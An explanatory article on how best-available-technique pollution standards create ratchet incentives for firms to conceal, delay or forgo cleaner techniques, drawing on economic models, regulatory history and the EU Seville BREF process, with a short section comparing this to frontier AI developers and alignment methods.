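# Ratchet effects and withheld safety innovations under best-available-technique standards

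## What best-available-technique rules require and how they create a ratchet

Some environmental laws require every firm in an industry to match the best pollution control that any firm in it has shown to work. Suppose a cement works under such a law finds a cheap change to its burner that cuts the nitrogen oxides in its exhaust gas from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200, and reports the result. Officials who collect data on the industry see that 200 is possible at a reasonable cost, and some years later they write that limit into the permit of every cement works in the country, including the one that made the discovery. Until then, the discoverer's emissions were comfortably below its limit, so it could run an old kiln harder or put off a repair. The new limit removes that margin and gives its competitors a new expense that they can trace to its report.

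The public benefits, as the law intends, when one plant's discovery makes a whole industry cleaner. But the plant's managers then have a reason to hesitate over the next discovery. Economists call the general pattern a ratchet effect. Good performance leads to a stricter requirement later, and that prospect weakens the incentive to perform well or to show that one can.

### Limits that follow technique

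Lawyers call a rule of this kind a technology-based standard. The regulator determines what controls an industry can achieve, technically and economically, and sets the limit on that basis. According to Colburn (2017), in *Technology-Based?*, such a standard is distinctive because it binds polluters regardless of the environmental benefit or the marginal cost, at least to a degree. The limit is usually a number, so a plant may use any equipment that meets it.

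The European version, best available techniques (BAT), means the most effective techniques for limiting pollution that a sector can adopt under economically and technically viable conditions. The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), the main EU law on industrial emissions, defines each word. "Techniques" include how an operator designs, runs and maintains a plant as well as the machinery, so a burner adjustment counts. A technique is "available" if someone has developed it on a scale that allows the sector to adopt it and operators can reasonably get access to it, even if nobody in the EU uses it yet. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate. A novel technique that has yet to be developed commercially is only an "emerging technique". The criteria annex of the original text, the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU*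 (2010), refers to methods "tried with success on an industrial scale".

Other instruments would treat the cement works differently. A limit based on harm depends on what people or ecosystems can tolerate, so a better burner does not change it. An emissions tax charges for each tonne. At €50 a tonne, a works that emits 1,000 tonnes a year pays €50,000, and halving its emissions saves it €25,000 a year whether or not it explains how. A government that learns how cheap the reduction was may later change the rate, so a tax does not entirely avoid the problem. Liability makes the polluter pay for damage after it occurs, so a cleaner burner means fewer or smaller claims.

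In practice, laws mix these. The European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Directive*, a summary of the 2024 revision, lists a new right for people whose health has suffered to claim compensation from those who breach the directive. Such claims will often depend on permit limits that authorities derived from BAT.

### Why lawmakers choose them

The history of toxic air pollutants in the United States helps explain why legislators moved from limits based on harm to limits based on technology. Morag-Levine (2024) recounts in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution* that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required limits on these pollutants that left "an ample margin of safety". Some of the substances may cause cancer even at very low concentrations, which makes it hard to identify a safe level. Over twenty years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)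 listed eight of them, out of hundreds of candidates, and regulated seven. In 1990 Congress named 189 substances in the statute and required their major sources to meet limits based on the maximum achievable control technology, with a health-based check on any remaining risk.

Under a technology-based rule, the regulator doesn't have to argue over what levels are safe. The rule also keeps up with progress, because each review of the limits can incorporate what industry has learned since the last one. Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, adds that such rules are easier to issue and enforce than the alternatives, and that they treat firms even-handedly. John Gardner, the US health secretary, made a similar fairness argument in 1967, when he told Congress that common emission levels for all competitors would be fair to every industry and every community.

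Senator Edmund Muskie, the main force behind the 1970 Act, worried that limits based on feasible controls would protect health too little, because what industry can achieve may fall short of what people need. The European Union addresses this problem by requiring permits to include additional measures where BAT alone cannot meet an environmental quality standard.

It is much less clear whether technology-based rules speed up or slow down innovation. The Environmental Law Institute, a US research organisation, concluded in a review that discharge standards based on "available" or "feasible" controls strongly discourage innovation. Wagner argues that they can reward firms for pioneering new technology. Colburn thinks nobody has yet answered the question rigorously. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping different firms together, since a company that sells scrubbers wants the rule to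 require better ones, while a company that has to buy them may not.

### One firm's target and the industry's bar

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in planned economies, where it involved a single factory and its own target. Soviet managers earned a bonus for meeting the annual output plan. The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts it at 40 to 60 percent of their monthly salary, with more for exceeding the plan. Planners then used each year's excess to set the next year's target. A manager who could produce 120 units against a target of 100 might therefore choose to produce only 103, because producing all 120 would earn a larger bonus that year but move the next year's target closer to 120 for the same basic bonus.

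Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treated this as a trade-off over many periods between reward now and harder targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modeled a planner who knows less about a factory's capacity than its managers do and cannot commit in advance to how the incentive scheme will change. Both assumptions apply easily to a pollution regulator. Freixas and colleagues expected some form of ratchet in any long relationship where one side knows more than the other, including taxation.

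The historical evidence for the ratchet is disputed. In 1980 the economist David Granick used statistics to challenge the accepted view that Soviet planners raised targets in response to good results. A reply, *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning*, used East German data to show that planners there adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance, and argued that Granick's own Soviet sources supported the same conclusion.

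If officials tightened only the permit of the cement works that improved its burner, the works would be in the position of the Soviet manager, who keeps an easier target by hiding spare capacity. This is the own-target ratchet. Under a best-available-technique rule, the same report tightens the standard for the whole industry, and this industry-wide ratchet creates different incentives. In an industry of ten works, nine that keep quiet gain little if the tenth reports its burner. Firms gain most from silence when they all keep quiet, which gives them a motive to agree to do so. The tighter standard also burdens competitors, sometimes more than the firm whose improvement prompted it, and in that case the firm may want to reveal the improvement.

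The industry-wide ratchet doesn't require firms to hide their inventions either. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) models a regulator who sees everything firms have invented and then revises one common standard. Firms in that model can still keep the standard less strict by inventing less.

How much one plant's result affects the limits for others depends on how the rule is written. US water law is at the strict end. According to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Congress intended its BAT limits to follow "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field", although the EPA must also weigh costs and the age of equipment. For new and modified major sources in areas with substandard air, the Clean Air Act bases limits on the lowest emission rate that any plant in the category achieves in practice, or on the strictest state requirement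 if that is lower. The Act's general standard for new plants is less strict. The EPA must show that the technology has an adequate track record and that the industry as a whole can achieve the limit; Morag-Levine quotes an EPA official who called the result the "least common denominator". The EU directive uses a range, the BAT-associated emission level, which covers what plants using BAT achieve under normal operation, so one exceptional result does not automatically become the limit for every plant.

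### Four ways to withhold a technique

A firm that fears a stricter standard can withhold a better technique by concealing it, delaying its use, using it below its potential or declining to develop it, and each of these leaves different evidence.

If the cement works tests the new burner but leaves the result out of its submissions to the authorities, there will still be test logs, messages between engineers, and perhaps a patent application as evidence. An investigator can compare these with the figures the firm submitted, but usually needs a whistleblower or a court to obtain them.

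The works might delay by holding back a finished design until the current review of limits has closed. To detect this, investigators would want to know when the engineers judged the design ready, when the firm ordered the parts, and whether the same company had already installed it in a country without such a rule. A rush of installations just after a review would be some evidence of deliberate delay, but firms also wait for reviews to avoid buying equipment that the new limit will make obsolete.

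Under-use shows up, if at all, in operating data. A plant whose filter could reach 150 milligrams may run it at 190 under a limit of 200. Its continuous measurements would then stay just below the limit for months, even though emissions in the supplier's acceptance tests were far lower. Saving money on the chemicals that clean exhaust gas produces the same pattern. Puller mentions a similarly ambiguous case, in which carmakers appear to have used fuel-saving technology to improve performance instead of mileage while the US fuel-economy standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon. This is consistent with under-use, but also with buyers wanting faster cars.

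Declining to develop a technique is the hardest to detect, because there is no technique to find. Analysts cited by Puller claimed that US carmakers in the 1970s deliberately worked slowly on emission controls to delay the standards. Supporting such a claim would require the stated reasons for cancelling projects, a comparison of inventive activity in similar industries under different rules, or research budgets, though a small budget alone proves little.

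The EU directive excludes research and the testing of new processes, and a technique counts as available only once someone has developed it on an adequate scale. A firm can therefore keep a technique out of BAT, without lying to anyone, by running a successful pilot and never building the full-size version.

### Other reasons for silence

None of this behaviour shows that the works kept quiet to avoid a tighter legal limit. One test is whether it would speak freely if the authorities credibly promised never to tighten any limit because of the new burner. If so, fear of a tighter limit was the motive. A firm guarding a trade secret would still hide the design from competitors, though it might brief the regulator in confidence or sell a licence. One that found the burner too expensive would still leave it unused, but might reconsider if fuel prices changed. A firm worried that the details would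 help a saboteur could publish the emission figures and share the design only with people it had vetted.

Firms often have several of these motives at once, and the law can link them. Because an available technique must be reasonably accessible to operators, a process that its owner keeps secret or refuses to license may, on a plain reading, fall outside BAT. The owner then faces a lower legal standard as a by-product of ordinary commercial secrecy. Evidence of secrecy is therefore much easier to find than evidence of a ratchet.

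### Why the question arises for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. An alignment method is a technique for making such a model pursue the goals and keep to the limits its developer intends. In one common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more answers of the kind they prefer. A safeguard is a narrower measure, around or inside the model, that blocks harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter on the model's output.

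Lawmakers who want to regulate AI companies face much the same problem the EPA faced with toxic air pollutants. Nobody can say with confidence what rate of misbehaviour in a powerful model is safe, and the methods for reducing it keep changing. A duty to keep up with the best known methods is therefore attractive, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, already refers to the state of the art. If such a duty follows whatever the most careful developer has shown to work, a company that publishes an effective but expensive alignment method may commit itself to paying for it indefinitely and give regulators grounds to demand it of every other developer.

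The other motives for silence also apply here. An alignment method can make a product better, so a developer may want to keep it from competitors, and a detailed account of how a model resists misuse can help people get round its defences. A developer that says little about its methods could be acting on any of these motives.

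## When hiding a better technique pays and when revealing it pays

Weitzman analysed the Soviet manager's trade-off using an explicit rule for how current output affects future targets. The simplest such rule adds a fixed share of any excess over the current target to the next one, and it gives a formula short enough to derive by hand.

### What one more unit is worth

Let b be the bonus for each unit above target, λ the share of any excess that planners add to the next year's target, and r the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the manager marks down future money. Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and keeps its later output as planned. It earns b at once. Next year's target is λ higher, which costs it λb. Because the factory now beats that target by λ less, the planners add less the year after, and the target is then only λ(1−λ) higher than it would have been.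 The increase keeps shrinking at that rate. In today's money, the losses come to

λb/(1+r) + λ(1−λ)b/(1+r)² + λ(1−λ)²b/(1+r)³ + … = λb/(r+λ)

and the extra unit is worth what remains of the bonus:

b − λb/(r+λ) = b·r/(r+λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 this is b/6, so a bonus of 60 roubles a unit motivates the manager only as much as 10 roubles would without the ratchet. Before discounting, the later losses add up to b, so the manager gains from the extra unit only because the losses come later. A more patient manager discounts those losses less and so gains less.

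For a regulated firm, b is what it saves by running cleaner, such as fuel or an emissions tax, and λ is the share of its improvement that officials build into the next limit. An industry-wide rule changes the result. Suppose officials tighten a common standard by half of any improvement in the average of ten equal plants. One plant's extra unit of improvement moves the average by a tenth of a unit, so that plant loses a tenth of 5b/6 and keeps eleven-twelfths of b. If officials follow the single best plant instead, the leader loses the full 5b/6, while the other nine can improve up to the leader's level without moving the standard, so only firms at or near the front have much to lose by improving.

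Companies can raise targets after a good year without weakening managers' incentives. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019, to distinguish higher targets from weaker incentives. Companies did raise targets after good performance, but managers who had done well in one year found the next year's target easier, on average, than before. The study therefore rejects the ratchet hypothesis. The pattern was stronger where good performers knew more than their superiors about future results and where long-term commitments were more credible. For pollution rules, a tighter limit after a review is therefore weak evidence of weaker incentives unless the new limit is also harder to meet for the firm that improved.

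### Hiding a low cost

Weitzman's manager knows in advance how planners will revise the target. In the model by Freixas and colleagues, planners don't commit to a revision rule, which makes the manager's private information valuable. The main version of the model has two periods and a factory whose productivity is either high or low. The manager knows which, but the planner knows only the odds. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit. To keep a low-productivity factory running, the payment has to cover its costs, so a high-productivity factory on the same terms makes a profit. That profit grows as the planner becomes more convinced that the factory's productivity is low, so the manager of a high-productivity factory has reason to make it look less productive in the first period.

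The planner can respond by paying more for early output than would make sense if the relationship lasted only one period, so that a good factory earns enough at the start to make revealing itself worthwhile. In some cases the factory still hides. Even when it reveals itself, the ratchet effect may force the planner to adopt a scheme that is wasteful in the short run to get the information.

Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, apply the same reasoning to a polluting plant. A regulator sets the minimum amount of pollution the plant must remove each year. A different authority taxes the remaining emissions at a rate too low to achieve the right amount of control by itself. The plant knows its cost of control, which stays the same from year to year. The regulator knows only the range of possible costs, but can see how much pollution the plant removes.

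A plant that considers only the current year cuts its emissions until removing one more tonne would cost as much as the tax on it. If its costs are low, it goes beyond the standard, and the regulator can work out its costs from how far beyond it goes. The regulator then raises the standard to the level that is best for society given those costs. Suppose a plant that anticipates this would save €20,000 in the first year by going beyond the standard, but from the second year on, the revised standard would cost it €5,000 a year more than the one it would face if it hid its costs. At a 10% discount rate, that extra cost, continued forever, has a present value of €50,000. The plant therefore removes exactly what the standard requires and pays tax it could have avoided. It would reveal its costs only if the extra annual cost were below €2,000.

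This is under-use meant to conceal a low cost. In the model, the plants most likely to do it are those that would otherwise have gone only slightly beyond the standard, since hiding costs them little. Plants with very low costs reveal themselves because hiding would give up too much in tax savings. A plant could also go beyond the standard by less than would be profitable, to pass for one with somewhat higher costs. Ambec and Coria exclude this option by assuming that the plant doesn't put too much weight on the future.

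The regulator's best reply is to start with a looser standard than would be right for a single year and tighten it later. The loose standard lets more plants profit by going beyond it, and each plant that does so reveals its cost. The regulator learns nothing more after the first period, so it then tightens the standard even for plants that did not reveal their costs. A higher tax also helps by making it more expensive for a plant to pretend its costs are higher. More plants would reveal their costs if the regulator could commit to tightening the standard less.

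Swedish rules on nitrogen oxides resemble this arrangement, since county authorities set a standard for each boiler and a national tax applies to the larger ones. Ambec and Coria collected the standards that applied to 739 boilers between 1980 and 2012. Authorities revised 60% of the standards for taxed boilers and 41% for untaxed ones. They were more likely to revise the standard of a taxed boiler if it had beaten that standard by more than the median. Across all revisions, they didn't tighten standards significantly more for boilers that had done better, but they did among boilers already running when the tax began. Officials apparently respond to good performance, as the theory requires, but the data do not establish that any operator held back to avoid a tighter standard.

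A firm can also hold back on innovation when neither side has private information. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) models a government that can see how far a domestic firm has got with a cleaner technology. The government wants a strict standard, but it also wants the firm to have its own technology ready. If the government waits until the firm is ready, the firm has a reason never to finish. If it sets a deadline instead and the firm misses it, the government will be tempted to postpone the standard.

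Their solution is an uncertain threat. In each period the government imposes the standard with some probability, and an unprepared firm must then license foreign technology. Suppose the firm has a 50% chance of success in the final stage of development, success is worth 10 to it, and money next period is worth 0.9 of money now. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.5, so it will try without a threat if development costs less than that. If early regulation would cost it 8, the threat can make it try at any development cost up to 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 + 8), or 8.1. If development costs more than that, the firm gives up and the government regulates at once.

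Regulation becomes less likely with each stage the firm completes, so the firm is rewarded for progress. But it tries less hard when the government places more value on having a domestic technology. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné conclude that governments that care too openly about competitiveness are "taken hostage". A firm gains from declining to develop a technique when officials will wait for the industry, but much less when they can impose somebody else's technique. Germany's environment minister Klaus Töpfer used a threat of this sort when he proposed to make carmakers take back the two million cars that Germans scrapped each year. The carmakers, especially Volkswagen, hurried to set up efficient systems for taking cars apart.

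### What changes when there are competitors

Each of these models has only one firm, so a stricter rule can only hurt it. A firm with competitors also has to consider how the rule affects them.

Suppose a firm has a cleaner technique that saves materials and would earn it €3 million a year in its newest plant. Using the technique would reveal it to officials. With probability 0.6, they would require it throughout the industry after four years. The firm would then have to fit it in its old plants too, where doing so is expensive, and would lose €10 million a year overall. With probability 0.4, officials would do nothing and the firm would go on earning €3 million a year. If the firm shelves the technique, it earns nothing from it. The discount rate is 10%.

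Without a duty, €3 million a year for ever is worth 30 (in millions of euros). With a duty, the firm earns 3 a year for four years, worth 9.5 today, and then loses 10 a year for ever, worth −68.3 today, which makes −58.8. Weighting the two outcomes gives

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (−58.8) ≈ −23

so the firm does better to shelve the technique. It would reveal it if the probability of a duty were below about one in three, or if officials took a little over ten years to act instead of four.

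Suppose the duty costs competitors more. Some close their old plants, prices rise, and the firm earns an extra €12 million a year once the duty applies. This adds 0.6 × 12 × 6.83, or about €49 million, to the value of revealing, where 6.83 is the present value of €1 a year forever, starting in year five. Revealing is then worth about +€26 million. It breaks even at an extra €5.7 million a year. Revealing can pay even if the duty costs the firm more than it brings in, because the firm also gets four years of savings and there is a chance that no duty ever comes.

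Economists call this motive raising rivals' costs, because the firm gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. The result also depends on whether the firm can use its technique in secret. If it can, staying silent is worth 30 instead of nothing, and revealing becomes the better choice only if the extra profit reaches about €13 million a year. A process change inside a factory is easier to use in secret than a new product feature, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart.

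A small lead over competitors may not be enough either. Puller gives a standard formula for two firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to make. If units are chosen so that the price falls from a maximum of a by 1 for each unit sold, a firm's profit is (a − 2c + d)²/9, where c is its own cost per unit and d is its rival's. A new standard therefore raises the firm's profit only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. Suppose a = 100 and both firms start with a unit cost of 10, so each earns 900. If the standard adds 4 to one firm's cost and 10 to its rival's, the first firm's profit rises to about 940. If it adds 4 and 6, the first firm's profit falls to about 860, even though its cost rises by less than its rival's.

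### Puller's model of an oligopoly

Puller combines the ratchet and the gain from rivals' higher costs in a four-step game. First, the regulator announces a standard for all firms. Each firm then decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper. Next, the regulator looks at the results and revises the standard to whatever is then best for society. Finally, the firms compete for customers. In this game, a firm can withhold a technique only by choosing not to develop it.

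A firm in this game innovates up to the point where the benefits of a little more innovation equal its costs:

cheaper compliance + higher costs for rivals = stricter standard for oneself + know-how that leaks to rivals + research spending

If the standard were fixed, the second and third terms would disappear. The larger of the two determines whether the firm innovates more or less than it would under a fixed standard.

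Puller then chose specific demand and cost curves and calculated the outcomes for one firm and for two, first when the regulator can commit to its original standard and then when it can't. The standard is the share of pollution per unit of output that firms must remove, and innovation is measured on a scale internal to the model.

| Industry and regulator | Standard | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain achieved |
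|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, regulator commits | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, regulator cannot commit | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator commits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator cannot commit | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist develops nothing if the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, and it gets a weaker standard as a result. With two equal firms, most of the problem disappears, because if one held back, the other could innovate more, prompt a stricter standard and leave the first with higher costs.

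The gain from revealing a technique depends on the innovator keeping its advantage. In Puller's model, innovation under a regulator that cannot commit fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's know-how passed to the other. At 80%, innovation fell to zero and the standard dropped to 0.90. A best-available-technique rule may push an industry toward this kind of sharing, because it covers only techniques that operators can reasonably obtain. Easy access makes it fairer to require a technique of everyone, but it also removes much of the inventor's reason to want the requirement.

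Puller made the two firms unequal by holding the leader's basic compliance cost at 0.25 and raising the laggard's from 0.25 to 0.90. When the laggard's cost is only somewhat higher and the regulator cannot commit, the leader has almost no reason to innovate further, because the regulator eases the standard to keep the laggard competitive. Once the laggard's cost passes roughly 0.6, the leader innovates heavily, the regulator responds with a very strict standard, and the laggard leaves the market. From about 0.8 upwards, the regulator gives up regulating, and both firms keep polluting profitably.

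Between about 0.55 and 0.75, where the laggard's cost is 2.2 to 3 times the leader's, a regulator that cannot commit to a standard gets more innovation than one that can, because the leader can use its own progress to raise a standard that isn't fixed. According to Puller, in the part of this range where the laggard leaves the market, consumers gain and pollution falls even though the leader becomes a monopolist.

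These numerical results are for one set of curves, and Puller warns that they are sensitive to which curves are chosen. They also assume that the regulator knows everything the firms know. In a real industry, a lagging firm close to failure would probably lobby hard and might well win a delay, which would reduce the leader's reward. The model is a strong argument that a ratchet need not reduce innovation, but a much weaker guide to how often the stronger incentive to innovate appears in practice.

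The two strategic motives reverse under an emissions tax that officials adjust. If pollution control becomes cheaper, the best tax rate falls, so an innovator gains from a lower tax on its own emissions but loses because its competitors also pay less. Puller finds the same reversal for tradable permits that the government auctions. Firms therefore fear making their own rules stricter only under standards, although they may have a reason to innovate less under any of the three policies.

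Several companies have behaved as if they wanted stricter rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency requirements. Chrysler favoured a higher US fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after it had dropped many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed one. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. It supported the international limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol and announced that it would start phasing out its own production a year early. Smaller producers were far behind. The head of the UN Environment Programme said the negotiations were all about who would gain an edge over whom.

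These cases fit the model, but the evidence about motives is mostly what observers and competitors inferred. DuPont might have developed the replacements because it expected a ban anyway. Regulators can also decline to make a leading firm's technique mandatory. When the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring the leading firm's efficiency would raise antitrust concerns.

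### Firms that sell the technique

When a regulator bases a stricter limit on an equipment supplier's product, every plant in the industry becomes a potential customer. Heyes and Kapur (2010), in *How Green Should Environmental Regulators Be?*, cite an estimate that such suppliers, rather than polluters, take out about 80% of the world's patents on pollution-control technology. If that is right, polluters could conceal everything they invent and most patented advances would still reach the regulator. But patents probably understate what polluters know, since a plant is less likely to patent a better way to run its kiln than a supplier is to patent a filter.

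Heyes and Kapur model one polluter and one outside supplier, who both invest in research before the regulator sets a standard. If the supplier's technology is cheaper to use, the polluter licenses it for a fee equal to

required reduction × supplier's bargaining share × saving per unit

Suppose the standard requires a reduction of 100 units, the polluter's own method costs €10 a unit, the supplier's costs €6, and the two split the saving equally. The supplier's fee is 100 × ½ × €4, or €200. If a better product leads the regulator to require 150 units, the fee rises to €300, or more if the product also increases the saving per unit. The supplier therefore earns more from the tightening of the standard that the polluter fears.

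The polluter can respond by doing research it never expects to use. A better in-house method reduces the saving the supplier can offer and therefore the fee. This spending is wasted from society's point of view. In the model, a supplier with strong bargaining power may even invest too much. If the polluter is the only innovator, it invests too little, as in Puller's model, because its own progress would make the standard stricter. Heyes and Kapur also mention that a polluter could in theory leave a superior in-house method unpatented and use a supplier's worse one to keep the standard weak. This never happens in their equilibrium, but an outside observer would struggle to detect it if it did.

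A patent can also let a polluter earn money from other firms' compliance, much as a supplier would. The oil company Unocal filed for a patent on cleaner-burning petrol in December 1990. In June 1991 it gave California's air regulator research results suggesting that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of petrol, but it didn't mention the patent application. In November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with critical parts of Unocal's patent claims. Unocal amended an application in 1992 to resemble the standards, and in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, it announced that it would collect royalties. Courts later allowed it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

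The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, alleged in 2003 that Unocal had kept quiet about the patent to get the standard it wanted. A first ruling dismissed the complaint because the law protects even misleading statements made in political lobbying. Puller treats the case as an example of raising rivals' costs. Unocal revealed the technique but concealed who would own it. The patent gave Unocal the protection against leaking know-how that Puller's innovators need, and the regulator's standard then created demand for the technique.

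### Why silence is hard to maintain

Hiding a technique protects a firm less when more firms could reveal it. Suppose five firms have the same technique and each independently reveals it with probability 0.2. The probability that all five hide it is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the probability that at least one reveals it is 0.67. With ten firms, that probability rises to 0.89.

This changes the value of silence in the earlier example. There, a firm that gained nothing from rivals' costs and was certain that everyone else would stay silent valued silence at 0 and revealing at −23. If four other firms may each reveal the technique with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one does is 0.59. If that disclosure brings the same chance of a duty on the same timetable, and the firm then uses the technique openly as well, silence is worth 0.59 × (−23), or about −14. Its advantage over revealing falls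 from 23 to less than 10. An outside supplier that was nearly certain to publish the technique would remove almost all of that advantage.

But the firms' choices are unlikely to be independent. Companies in one industry often use the same engineers and consultants and face the same costs, so if one has a reason to keep quiet, the others probably do too. They can also agree to keep quiet, as competition authorities have accused carmakers of doing. Puller cites an earlier model by Dennis Yao in which firms choose their research spending jointly and spend too little when the regulator doesn't know what they could achieve.

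Joint research need not have this effect if members can also work alone. US carmakers and oil refiners started a joint programme on cleaner petrol in October 1989, but Unocal and ARCO, another oil company, continued their own research. According to Puller's analysis, a joint venture is a poor way to hold everyone back because a member might get ahead by itself. The danger is greatest when all research goes through the venture.

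A labour-market experiment supports the idea that competition weakens the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured employers or workers. The result carries over to pollution rules only in part, because an able worker whose employer raises the quota can look for another employer, while a cement works can't change regulators without moving. For a regulated firm, competition helps mainly because a rival or supplier may reveal the technique first.

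### Conditions that favour hiding or revealing

A firm has more reason to conceal, delay, under-use or decline to develop a better technique when:

- officials tighten its own limit in response to its own results, or follow the best plant and it is the best plant;
- the new limit is likely to come soon and the firm cares about profits many years ahead;
- compliance would cost it nearly as much as its competitors, or more;
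- competitors can copy the technique easily once they know of it;
- it can use the technique without anyone noticing, or loses little by leaving it unused;
- it is a monopolist, or all firms that could discover the technique make their research decisions together;
- officials will postpone a strict standard for as long as the industry says it isn't ready.

A firm has more reason to reveal it when:

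- the resulting standard would raise competitors' costs by much more than its own, about twice as much in the simple two-firm case;
- it holds a patent on the technique or sells the equipment, and the standard would create customers;
- using the technique openly saves a lot of money, for example because the tax on emissions is high;
- a rival or an outside supplier will probably reveal something similar soon;
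- officials can impose a foreign or competing technique if the firm has none of its own;
- its results would have little effect on the limit, because officials look at the average of many plants.

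## How the Seville process turns plant data into binding limits

How much a firm risks by revealing a better technique depends on how officials turn plant results into limits. In the European Union they do this through the Seville process, the exchange of information that determines BAT for each industrial sector. The European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions, the Seville office that runs the process, reports in *Science at the heart of EU Policy* that the resulting rules apply to more than 52,000 industrial and farming installations.

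Each review produces a BAT reference document, or BREF, for one sector or one cross-sector subject. One part of the BREF, the BAT conclusions, becomes EU law and the reference for permits. The procedure follows guidance in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012*. The ceramics industry, whose products include bricks and tiles, is the first to go through a review under the 2024 revision of the industrial emissions directive. According to the bureau's list, *BAT reference documents*, the previous ceramics BREF dates from August 2007, the report of the new review's kick-off meeting from February 2021, and the final draft from April 2026.

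### The working group and its wish list

For each review, the Commission assembles a technical working group of experts from member states, industry, environmental organisations and its own services. More than 130 experts took part in the final meeting on ceramics in February 2026, according to the bureau's *BREF News* (2026). A standing forum representing the same groups nominates the members, and European trade associations may coordinate the industry's nominations. A brickmaker therefore often reaches the group through its association, which has to speak for all its members. This favours an industry that wants to keep its present limits over a single firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs.

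Equipment suppliers can correct for this. The European Commission recommends inviting them, as members or as outside experts, if they have technical knowledge of the equipment and don't merely trade in it. A supplier's employee who joins the group is supposed to represent suppliers in general. Suppliers have a commercial interest in a stricter limit, as Heyes and Kapur modelled.

Before the kick-off meeting, each member sends the bureau a list of "wishes", such as emission levels that look out of date, new techniques to consider and data to collect. The meeting then settles the scope of the review and the questionnaire for plants. A firm with a better burner can conceal it at this stage by not mentioning it to its association. If nobody else knows about it, the questionnaire may contain no question that would reveal it.

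If an operator withholds a technique, such as a burner, a supplier or a national official who has inspected the plant could still propose it. A single installation anywhere in the world may be enough to support a technique as BAT. When the evidence comes from only one plant, or only from outside the EU, the technical working group has to examine thoroughly whether the technique would work across the sector. An industry that dislikes a foreign technique can then argue that European plants are different.

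### What the questionnaires reveal

Members have about six months after the kick-off meeting to collect data. Operators complete a common questionnaire for individual plants, because combined figures from several plants usually don't show which technique achieved which result. They report their emissions and techniques, how they measured the emissions, the averaging period, and whether the plant was running normally.

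A firm cannot easily hide emissions that its permit requires it to monitor, because national authorities hold the results and have to make them public. Costs, production volumes and process details are easier to keep from outsiders. It is hardest to discover how clean a plant could be if its operator tried harder, because emission records show only how it ran.

Some of the questions help to detect under-used cleaning equipment. Operators report how much pollutant enters and leaves the equipment, and anything that prevents them from using it at full capacity. Suppose the gas enters with 1,000 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre and leaves with 400, so the equipment removes 60%. If its supplier tells the working group that it can remove 80%, the group can ask why the plant isn't emitting 200. The operator may be saving money on chemicals or have a technical problem.

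A plant can also drop out of the data without refusing to answer. The bureau disregards questionnaires that are largely incomplete or contain too many errors, and it accepts information after the deadline only in exceptional circumstances. A firm that holds back a finished technique for a few months may therefore keep it out of the whole review. The target for updating a BREF is eight years after the last version.

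Working group members check the data they collect before passing them on. The bureau then verifies the data, and it can request more information, visit plants and contact people outside the group. Members can see and comment on each other's non-confidential submissions on a shared website. Member states must also report separately to the Commission on emissions, permit limits and progress with new techniques, according to the draft decision in Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law. These measures are better at catching errors than omissions, because a site visit may expose a false figure, but no one can arrange to visit a pilot plant they don't know about.

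### What a firm may keep confidential

Under the 2012 guidance, a firm that considers information confidential must say so and give a reason when submitting it. The bureau can still use the information in its assessment, but may publish it in the BREF only if it is an important basis for the conclusions and the firm specifically agrees. Otherwise, the bureau can combine the figures with those of other plants or remove the names.

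*Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), which revised the industrial emissions directive, also restricts who sees confidential data during the review. The Commission receives the data in full, as do officials of member states and EU agencies who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else receives an anonymised version. However, if anonymised data would make an effective exchange of information impossible, representatives of environmental organisations and trade associations may see the originals after signing the same kind of agreement. Nobody may use the data for any purpose other than the review.

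These rules help a firm that fears being copied but do little for one that fears a tighter limit, because the officials who see its full data will also draft the conclusions or vote on them. Removing names may not achieve much in a small sector either. If only two plants in Europe make a product, each will recognise the other's figures.

Secrecy about the design can also keep a technique out of BAT, since operators must have reasonable access to it and the conclusions must include a description that operators and permit officials can use. If a firm reported excellent emissions but kept its design secret, the working group could struggle to require the same result of other firms.

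### From plant results to a range

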